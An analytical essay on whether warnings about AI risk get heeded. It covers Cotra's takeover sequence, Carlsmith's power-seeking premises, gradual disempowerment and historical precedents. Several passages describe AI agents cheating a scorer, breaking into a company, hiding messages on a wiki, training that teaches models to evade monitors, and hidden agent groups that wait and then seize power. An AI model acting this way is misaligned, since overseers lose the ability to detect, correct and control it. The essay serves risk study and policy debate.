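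Finally, the agents use this dependence to seize power by force. They would need the ability to defeat any remaining resistance and a reason to try. The reason is the least certain part of the account, because an agent that pursues a high score on a test has no obvious reason to seize power. Cotra suggests that a hidden group of agents might gradually change its purpose. If the group began by helping other agents cheat, the versions best at preserving and expanding themselves would last. This is possible, but nobody has observed a group of agents developing this way over several generations of models.

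A sequence with six uncertain steps may seem very unlikely. If each step had a 50% chance, independently of the others, the probability of the whole sequence would be

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

But rapid AI progress would make several of the steps more likely at once, by leaving less time for checks and making it more tempting to delegate. Suppose there is an even chance of fast or slow progress, and each step has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the probability of the whole sequence is now

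(0.5 × 0.8⁶) + (0.5 × 0.2⁶) ≈ 0.13

These numbers are invented, but treating the steps as independent would repeat the mistake rating agencies made about mortgage securities. The example also suggests that slowing down would help more than fixing any single step. More time would not guarantee safety, though, because, as Cotra points out, a well-hidden group could wait.

Warnings could appear at any of these points, such as unexplained computing costs, gaps in the records or odd behaviour in a new model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and escape its closed environment. The company uses the model for AI research anyway, because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. Some of its employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact,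 or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Wasil and colleagues recommend a government hotline staffed by AI experts, regular interviews with company employees, resident inspectors, an emergency unit and practice drills. A hotline helps only if somebody has noticed a problem, so inspectors would be more useful for finding a deployment that nobody inside the company knows about.

### Why warnings may become rarer

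Cotra fears that the July attack may be the last clear warning because the agents seemed to think so little about people. They worked hard to fool an automatic scorer because a research paper had led them to expect one. She thinks that if they had expected people to check their work, they might have put the same effort into avoiding notice. This would not have taken much more ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the model some of them ran on, also serves as a chatbot and knows a great deal about people.

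In 2021, Carlsmith made a more general argument that resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. As AI systems get better at predicting what people will catch, open misbehaviour may become less common even if the systems' aims have not improved. He added that an AI might learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns not to get caught. In that case, there could be very little open misbehaviour even if AI improved gradually.

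A company's response to a warning can also make the next one harder to see. Patel's interview with Cotra covers one way this could happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at training tasks and cheats in 200 of them. A monitor catches 150 of these, and the company throws them out. Of the 850 attempts that remain, 50 are successful cheats that the monitor missed, and training rewards them. If the company keeps doing this, it may teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't catch. Cotra would rather remove the tasks that rewarded cheating, and perhaps go back to a version of the model from before the problem started.

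Something similar can happen more slowly when a company shelves a misbehaving model and tries slightly different training methods until the problem no longer appears. The new method may have fixed the problem or only hidden it. Cotra also thinks OpenAI was wrong to lock away the main model involved in the July attack, because researchers could have learned from it under tighter security.

So far, though, public reports of such incidents have increased as models have become more capable. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists several besides the ones at Hugging Face and Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own hacking test. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it as another message board.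 OpenAI also confirmed an earlier attack on RubyGems, a software service, but said the agents involved had done only harmless tasks.

The decline that Carlsmith predicted has not appeared in public reports. Some of the increase in reports must come from people looking harder. The wiki edits went unreported for months even though anyone could have seen them. If reports start to fall, the decline will be as hard to interpret as the one in Karnofsky's story.

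### Carlsmith's six premises

To estimate the risk of a permanent loss of control by 2070, Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that can plan and understand how power would help them (65%).
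2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still seem attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

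Multiplied together, these give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. The answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, depending on whether he used optimistic or pessimistic values for each premise. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained why he was going to work for the company and wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate is broader than the earlier ones because it has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to power-seeking AI.

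Warnings matter most directly to premise 4. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so for the premise to be true, people must have responded to them inadequately. Suppose the probability of premise 4 is 90% if people ignore the early warnings and 30% if they act on them well. His 65% estimate for the premise would then imply a 58% chance that people ignore them.

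The values in the table are invented. In the right-hand column, premises 1 and 2 are certain. Someone might think this reasonable now that companies are competing to build agents that can plan and hack for days.

| | Premises 1 and 2 as in 2021 | Premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's numbers for premises 3 to 6 | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| People ignore early warnings (premise 4 at 90%) | 7.1% | 13.7% |
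| People act on early warnings (premise 4 at 30%) | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| People also contain major failures better (premise 5 at 20%) | 1.2% | 2.3% |

With these numbers, ignoring the warnings triples the risk. A company that trains away the visible symptoms belongs in the second row, even if everyone there believes they acted on the warning. Carlsmith worried about this too, and he also thought some developers might understand the danger and continue anyway for profit or power. He compared this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remained a problem decades later.

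In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that listing everything that has to go wrong, as that paper does, might lead people to underestimate the danger. He thought it would be better to ask what has to go right. Suppose lasting safety requires a technical solution, leading companies that use it, and governments that stop everyone else from developing AI without it. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of getting all three is only about 51%. People often give fairly moderate probabilities to each item on a list, so a long list can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

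Carlsmith had tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with only three premises, and again with premises about things going well. He got about the same answer each time, but admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six. He noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. Nate Soares, another reviewer, put the risk above 77%. He expected the world to respond inadequately to any warning shots it got. He thought such warnings could come only from a narrow range of AI systems, capable enough to do serious damage but still weak enough for people to stop.

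Because these disagreements are so large, the 5% figure is useful mainly for showing what people disagree about, and much less as a measurement. For example, someone who thinks governments would respond forcefully to an AI disaster that cost $1 trillion should assign premise 5 a low probability, even if they think alignment is very difficult.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

An AI system could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) outlines a pathway in which a model has abilities that could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, somebody releases such a weapon, and many people are injured or die. The early warning might be a test showing that the model provides real help, or evidence that users can get around the safeguards on a model that is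 already public.

Ignoring that warning would not by itself cause a pandemic. Somebody would have to want one and keep trying to cause it. The model would have to offer help that the person could not easily get elsewhere, and the person would need materials and practical skill. The disease would then have to spread faster than health services could contain it. Governments can make each of these conditions less likely, for instance by controlling access to dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks early. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reviewed company and government tests and thought that the models of early 2025 probably did not substantially increase the risk, but that later ones might.

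The pandemic would also have to be far worse than COVID-19 to count as a global catastrophe. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of the world's population. Even a disease that killed a large share of humanity might leave survivors who could rebuild, and unlike a hostile AI, the disease would not plan ways around their efforts.

If such a pandemic happened, people might never find out whether AI had played a part, just as they still don't know where COVID-19 came from. To show that AI had contributed to an attack, investigators would need to find the attacker, recover the model's responses, and work out whether the attacker could have succeeded without them. An attacker who used an open model on a private computer might leave no record with any company.

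Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance of such an attack in a given year, and that AI raises this to 0.5%. If an attack then happens, the chance that it would not have happened without AI is

(0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 80%

There is still a 20% chance that AI made no difference. In practice nobody would know the two rates, so companies and governments could argue about AI's role indefinitely. The victims would have died partly because someone ignored a warning about AI, but the public might conclude only that pandemic preparation must improve. A government that wants to prevent this has to act on test results and failed attempts, because it may get no clear lesson from the disaster.

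### Harm that builds up without a disaster

Bales describes a catastrophe he calls a polycrisis, in which AI causes many harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality, that make one another worse. It does not depend on a sudden takeover or any one attack. He assumes that power stays divided among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions.

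These problems can lead to catastrophe by weakening society's ability to respond. High unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that makes a country harder to govern. Frequent emergencies use up money and expert attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the effects, so the people with the most power to fix the problems may have the least reason to.

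Consider an invented country that can deal with ten emergencies a year. Every emergency it fails to resolve carries over to the next year and also reduces its capacity by one. With ten emergencies a year, it copes indefinitely. With 12, it falls apart:

| | New emergencies | Carried over | Capacity | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
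| Year 4 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 26 |

The 12 emergencies in the fourth year may be no worse than those in the first, so nobody can point to one event as the warning the country should have heeded. The useful warning is the small backlog at the end of the first year, when hiring more people would still be fairly cheap.

A real government can add capacity when it sees a backlog growing, and AI might help it do so. Bales deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. Some of the harms have also been smaller than feared. He notes that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results by early 2025. To get from a badly governed country to a permanent global catastrophe, he needs a further step, such as a few people gaining extreme power, or an AI takeover that succeeds because society is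 too weak to resist.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that Bales draws on, gives a different reason why people could permanently lose control. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied. States funded by oil instead of taxes are a partial precedent, since their rulers can often ignore the public.

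Each step would be hard to refuse. A company that replaces its managers with AI might make better decisions, and its competitors would have to replace theirs too. A government might find that AI gives better advice than its officials. After enough of these changes, even if every AI did what its owner asked, people might still have the right to vote and own property but have little influence over the institutions that protect those rights.

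For this to become a catastrophe, people would also have to lose the ability to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people who delegate a decision may still have control over it, because they may be able to replace the system or change the rules. According to Bales, they might fail because the people in charge may benefit from the arrangement, anyone who gives up AI alone may fall behind, or people may no longer have the skills to do the work themselves. A less pessimistic possibility is that voters use their remaining power early on to secure a share of the wealth AI creates and reserve some decisions for people.

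To detect gradual changes before they become permanent, governments could track the share of national income that goes to workers and test whether important services can still run without AI. They would have to decide in advance how much change is too much, because the figures might never move enough in a single year to cause alarm.

### Will institutions adapt in time?

People have limited dangerous technologies before. Carlsmith notes that countries such as the United States built fewer reactors after some well-known nuclear accidents, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice serious problems well before they become catastrophic, and presumably would not keep building systems that fail in frightening ways.

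Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI interrupted its training. According to 80,000 Hours, 30 members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Senator Hawley opened an investigation. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies shared safety standards.

But asking companies questions is easier than changing how they build AI. Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's first answers "insufficient". More than 100 companies pledged to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks, but the pledge contained no binding commitments. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats the ability to hold back AI development as a separate requirement for safety, alongside safety research and better risk assessment. Governments and companies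 have done more to investigate the danger than to make sure they could stop AI development together if they had to.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. After Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to noticeably raise productivity, because factory owners had to reorganize their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with major decisions, and that developers and customers could meanwhile control it with familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic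 cut-offs.

This is a good argument against the later parts of Cotra's sequence. An army may take many years to hand over its weapons to AI, and an AI that wanted to seize power would face physical limits that could stop it. Carlsmith also emphasizes these limits. An AI might need enormous computing power, money, laboratories or human help, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

The argument is much weaker when applied to AI companies themselves. A company's researchers can start using a new model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or a redesigned factory. The company also already owns the computers that a rogue deployment would need. For this reason, Cotra worries more about rogue agents inside AI companies than on the open internet. The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because familiar methods might have prevented it. But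 one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to use those methods well enough.

A good record in less important jobs is also better evidence of competence than of loyalty. Those jobs should expose an AI that makes careless mistakes, but not necessarily one that behaves well because it expects people to check. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They may be right, but developers would have to solve it before they could rely on the record.

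Slow adoption therefore helps institutions only if they learn what has gone wrong while they still have time to adapt. A government could spend ten years carefully introducing AI into its army and still end up with a model whose developer had lost control of the training in the second year.

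## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether a clearer warning would be heeded

Institutions can use their remaining time only if something persuades them to act. The table compares what persuaded people to act in seven earlier cases and what had stopped them from acting sooner.

| Case | Who warned | Where the warning got lost | What outweighed it | What brought change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
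| Challenger | The contractor's engineers | Managers overruled them and did not tell the officials with the final say | Launch schedule, 24 flights without a loss | Seven deaths and a presidential commission |
| Columbia | Engineers who wanted images of the wing | Managers saw no need for the images | Schedule, years of safe landings | Seven more deaths |
| 2008 crisis | Born, Gramlich, Rajan, some lenders' staff | Senior officials heard it and mostly disagreed | Profits, trust in markets | The crash |
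| Chernobyl | Engineers at other Soviet plants | Between organizations, and in promises nobody kept | Belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur | The explosion |
| Ozone hole | Molina and Rowland | Governments acted, but only partly for a decade | Cheap, useful chemicals and unproven harm | A visible hole, with talks already planned |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic experts, then the WHO | Governments accepted it in general and acted late | Cost, uncertainty, an earlier mild pandemic | Full hospitals |
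| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team, a monitoring tool, two employees | Inside OpenAI, at several points | Release schedule, if the New York Times' sources are right | The victim's announcement and a third alert |

In most of these cases, people treated a run of luck as evidence of safety. NASA pointed to shuttles that had landed safely, lenders pointed to low default rates, and the mild swine flu of 2009 made the next pandemic warning easier to dismiss. But the earlier launches took place in warmer weather, house prices had been rising, and the 2009 virus was weaker, so these outcomes were weak evidence of what would happen in worse conditions.

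People who wanted to carry on also usually got the benefit of the doubt. The ozone treaty is one exception, because governments signed it before anyone had proved what caused the hole. The rescue of AIG in 2008 is another, but by then the harm looked days away.

Competition explains less of why warnings were ignored than the debate about AI might suggest. It mattered a great deal to the banks, but NASA's managers were trying to keep to a schedule, and the Soviet reactor designers had no competitors. An agreement to slow the AI race would therefore remove one reason to ignore warnings but leave others, including deadlines, secrecy and reluctance to reopen a decision.

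The remedies differ too. Better reporting might have stopped Challenger's launch, and it would have helped at Chernobyl and at OpenAI in May. It would have done little at the Fed, which had already heard all three warnings. Several heads of AI companies give the warning themselves. They most resemble Robert Rubin, who says he privately agreed with Born. A clearer warning would add little to what these executives already say in public, but it could matter more to their rivals, to governments and to voters.

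People sometimes changed course without first suffering a disaster. Taiwan and South Korea prepared for COVID-19 after much smaller outbreaks, and OpenAI interrupted its training after a break-in that injured nobody. But in both cases, the people who changed were those who had been scared themselves.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want to halt frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. These criteria overlap with the five conditions for treaties but deal more with how people react. The grades below for the Hugging Face incident are judgments.

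| Criterion | What it asks | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could this kind of event plausibly happen? | Yes, it did |
| Timely | Does it come while people can still prevent the worst? | Probably |
| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | No |
| Sudden | Is there one moment that everybody notices? | Partly, since details came out over weeks |
| Unexpected | Does it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Depends on the person |
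| Attributed to AI | Do people think AI caused it? | Mostly |
| Backlash | Does it turn people against further AI development? | Partly |
| Ready response | Is there a workable policy with well-placed supporters? | For reporting and off switches, yes; for a joint slowdown, no |

The lowest grade is the easiest to defend. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the controls, but the company shut down the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The theft of code from a site used mainly by programmers is much more like the Ukrainian attack, and it involves no power cut.

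Other grades could easily be different. Ajeya Cotra wrote that the attack surprised her, while the security engineer Horatau saw a familiar mistake with a sandbox. Someone who had taken Karnofsky's story seriously might have been alarmed but not surprised. The grade for "timely" depends on when AI will be able to resist a shutdown, which nobody knows. The backlash is hard to grade because company employees and state legislators called for a slower pace, while other companies mainly promised to cooperate on defence.

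Some of the criteria also conflict. An early incident leaves more time to respond, but early AI systems can do less damage, so the incident is less likely to be visceral. A response can be ready only if somebody expected the event. The best case is probably an incident that astonishes the public but that a few officials expected and prepared for.

The same researchers graded several future events and thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response. An AI-assisted pandemic would be terrifying but hard to trace to AI. Much better military drones would make generals want more of them. An attack on a power grid might turn people against the foreign government behind it. But the researchers were grading whether each event would produce a halt. A much weaker event might be enough to make companies report incidents to the government, and the Hugging Face attack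 may have been strong enough for that.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so someone who already doubts the danger can call the same event a minor bug that has since been patched. OpenAI described the attack both ways, as an "outlier scenario" and as a "warning shot".

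An incident can still make a policy easier to defend. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are bad at acting on abstract risks in advance, and that after an incident they are being asked to respond to a demonstrated failure rather than prevent a hypothetical one. This seems true of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors could point to a real attack. This advantage doesn't extend to policies for dangers that no incident has yet demonstrated.

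### How an alarm becomes old news

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named a general problem after him in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still too weak. By the time the technology improves, people have come to believe that only fools worry about it.

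This differs from the normalization of deviance, because with AI there is often no original rule to go back to, and the first dismissal is right. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the first cases of AI deceiving people or trying to escape have already occurred, in systems too weak to threaten anyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, which they wrote in August 2025, describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". They argue that a slightly more competent escape attempt won't be news, and that one that works will come too late. If open misbehaviour also becomes rarer as models improve, there will be even fewer chances to correct the habit of dismissing warnings.

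Sceptics draw a different lesson from Lemoine. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* uses his claim to introduce its discussion of a rise in extreme rhetoric, which it says can push policymakers into strict rules that prevent useful innovation. The two sides want opposite policies, but both think premature alarms do harm. People who expect serious danger later have a strong reason to be careful about what they call dangerous now.

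Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against the strongest version of the Lemoine effect. People had known for more than a year about laboratory experiments in which models tried to escape, but when agents actually broke into a company, OpenAI stopped some of its training and members of Congress introduced a bill within two days. People evidently still distinguished a contrived experiment from a real attack, though they may respond less strongly by the tenth such attack.

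Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people will respond to a disaster by building more AI. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter one.

This has happened before. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, it frightened Americans into acting quickly. Congress passed a large education law within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. In 2025, after hackers used Claude in a spying campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. Trump's June 2026 order also encourages developers to give organizations that run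 critical infrastructure early access to powerful models.

Using AI to counter the dangers of AI isn't always a mistake. A hospital under attack from AI-assisted hackers may need AI to find its weak points before they do. But AI is a poor defense against misalignment, because the hospital would be relying on the kind of system whose aims are in doubt.

People can also heed a warning and still not know what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that AI developers mostly retrain a model until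 the bad behaviour becomes rare. That is a little unfair to OpenAI's inquiry, which found concrete faults in its test set-up and training, although OpenAI could not identify anything inside the model as specific as a damaged wire.

### Does anyone have to die first?

According to an argument published in August 2026, the usual precedents are the wrong comparison. Politicians could risk waiting for a Chernobyl or a September 11 because such a disaster was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. Leaders who understand this should take the risk as seriously as a possible war.

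On this view, the obstacle is that most people have not looked closely at the danger, and more of them become worried every year. Public statements and harmless incidents can therefore draw the attention that a disaster would. Anger about jobs could also help. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. That anger might slow AI development, but it might just as easily lead to retraining schemes that do not restrict frontier AI.

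The argument's main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details. The example is awkward for the argument because American leaders understood the danger early and still built the bomb, partly for fear that Germany would get it first. The two countries then disagreed over the details for decades while building tens of thousands of warheads, even though their leaders' own lives were at stake.

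The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits better. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and by the following August they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. It did not take the destruction of a city to make the leaders act, but they had lived through a near miss themselves. They agreed only to modest steps, and the arms race continued.

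People in danger won't heed a warning they don't believe, and Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax. Even belief may not be enough. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk includes the risk to his own life, and he still works at Anthropic, perhaps because he thinks he can reduce the risk there. But a leader could justify keeping a national lead the same way, and in Tan's model of a race, the shared disaster cancels out of each side's calculation.

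The claim that no disaster is needed is therefore right, since governments acted without one both in the ozone treaty and after the missile crisis. But in neither case did leading powers give up something they thought decisive because of an argument alone.

### What Americans thought after the break-ins

Polls give little evidence of whether the summer's incidents changed minds, because few pollsters published answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, is one exception. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey taken earlier in September, reported growing concern. Both could be right,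 because a break-in at a software company might make AI seem riskier in general but gives most people little reason to expect more harm in their own daily lives.

Comparing results from different pollsters can mislead. In May, before the incidents, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, after AI agents had broken into companies, the figure was 64%, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The break-ins are unlikely to have reassured people. The two polls used different samples and probably different wording, which can greatly affect answers on this subject. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The following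 June, only 27% of voters told another pollster that AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the Hugging Face attack, because the September polls also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Opinion was also souring before the attack. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The Pew Research Center finished the interviews for that report on June 28, before the attack, although it published the report in August.

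The clearest long-term change is among liberals. The share who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This gap could become a problem for any law that needs votes from both parties. For now, though, 54% of Republicans in Labow's poll also thought AI was developing too fast.

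People lack a sense of urgency about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that only 6% of voters in early June named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably cause extinction left it off their list, and they made up 25% of all voters. The title goes further than the data, because a voter can care about something and see nothing to be done. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver who feared for his job said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

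Even after an attack by autonomous agents, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting alone.

Support for moderate rules is already very high. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A clearer warning would have to make Americans care enough about the issue to vote on it, and give them somebody to vote for, but it would not have to change what most of them want.

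### Alarms without a disaster

The seven cases share the weakness that Charles Perrow found in accident investigations, because the danger was real in all of them. Imagine 1,000 warnings, of which people ignore 800 and heed 200. Suppose that heeding a warning makes no difference at all, and that 2.5% of both groups end in disaster:

800 × 0.025 = 20 disasters after ignored warnings

200 × 0.025 = 5 disasters after heeded warnings

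In this example, people ignore most warnings, and ignoring them doesn't cause disasters. A historian who studies the 25 disasters will still find that people had ignored the warning in four out of five, and may wrongly conclude that this caused the disasters.

The case studies do better than this because investigators traced how each fault led to the disaster. Heeding Boisjoly would have saved Challenger's crew that morning, whatever the statistics. But to learn how often ignored warnings come true, we have to look at warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

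A 2013 review for the European Environment Agency examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were cases of needless regulation. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. This suggests that people call warnings false alarms too readily, but the agency favours precaution, and the result may not apply to a new technology.

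The year 2000 computer bug is the most famous candidate. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. One of the worse failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

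Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent much less, and also had few problems. That is evidence of some waste, although those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use repairs that others had already paid for. The fault was real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. The episode was mostly a case of a danger averted, though the repairs probably cost too much.

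It is also an example of people acting on a warning without a disaster to prompt them, but conditions were unusually good. The date was fixed, anyone could test for the fault, and a bank that ignored it would mainly have damaged its own business. An AI developer has no such deadline or test, and most of the harm from ignoring a warning would fall on other people.

GPT-2 comes closer to a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, and in August two students published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the complete model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could then use it and no great harm followed, so the precaution was probably unnecessary for GPT-2. The precaution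 also did little harm, and OpenAI had presented it partly as an experiment in how to release such models.

The fear about GPT-2 was more premature than absurd, because later models do write convincing spam and impersonate people. People still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a new model is too dangerous to release, which is an example of the Lemoine effect. The company might be exaggerating again, but whether a new model can break into computers has to be judged on evidence about that model.

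It is still unclear whether the 2023 pause letter's warning was right. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how the public moved on and started using AI to plan birthday parties. No catastrophe has followed in more than three and a half years, but the letter did not predict one by a certain date, and the systems its signers feared most may not exist yet.

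The letter could also be right about the danger but wrong about the remedy, as Amodei's doubts about a slowdown in 2023 imply. But governments might have used a slowdown to start building the verification tools that company employees were still asking for in July 2026. If AI far beyond human ability arrives and does no great harm, critics will call the letter a false alarm, while its signers will credit the safety work done since.

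The outcome alone can't settle that argument. It would help if people who give warnings and people who dismiss them wrote down in advance what they expect, by when, and what evidence would change their minds. The AI 2027 team partly did this for its own warning.
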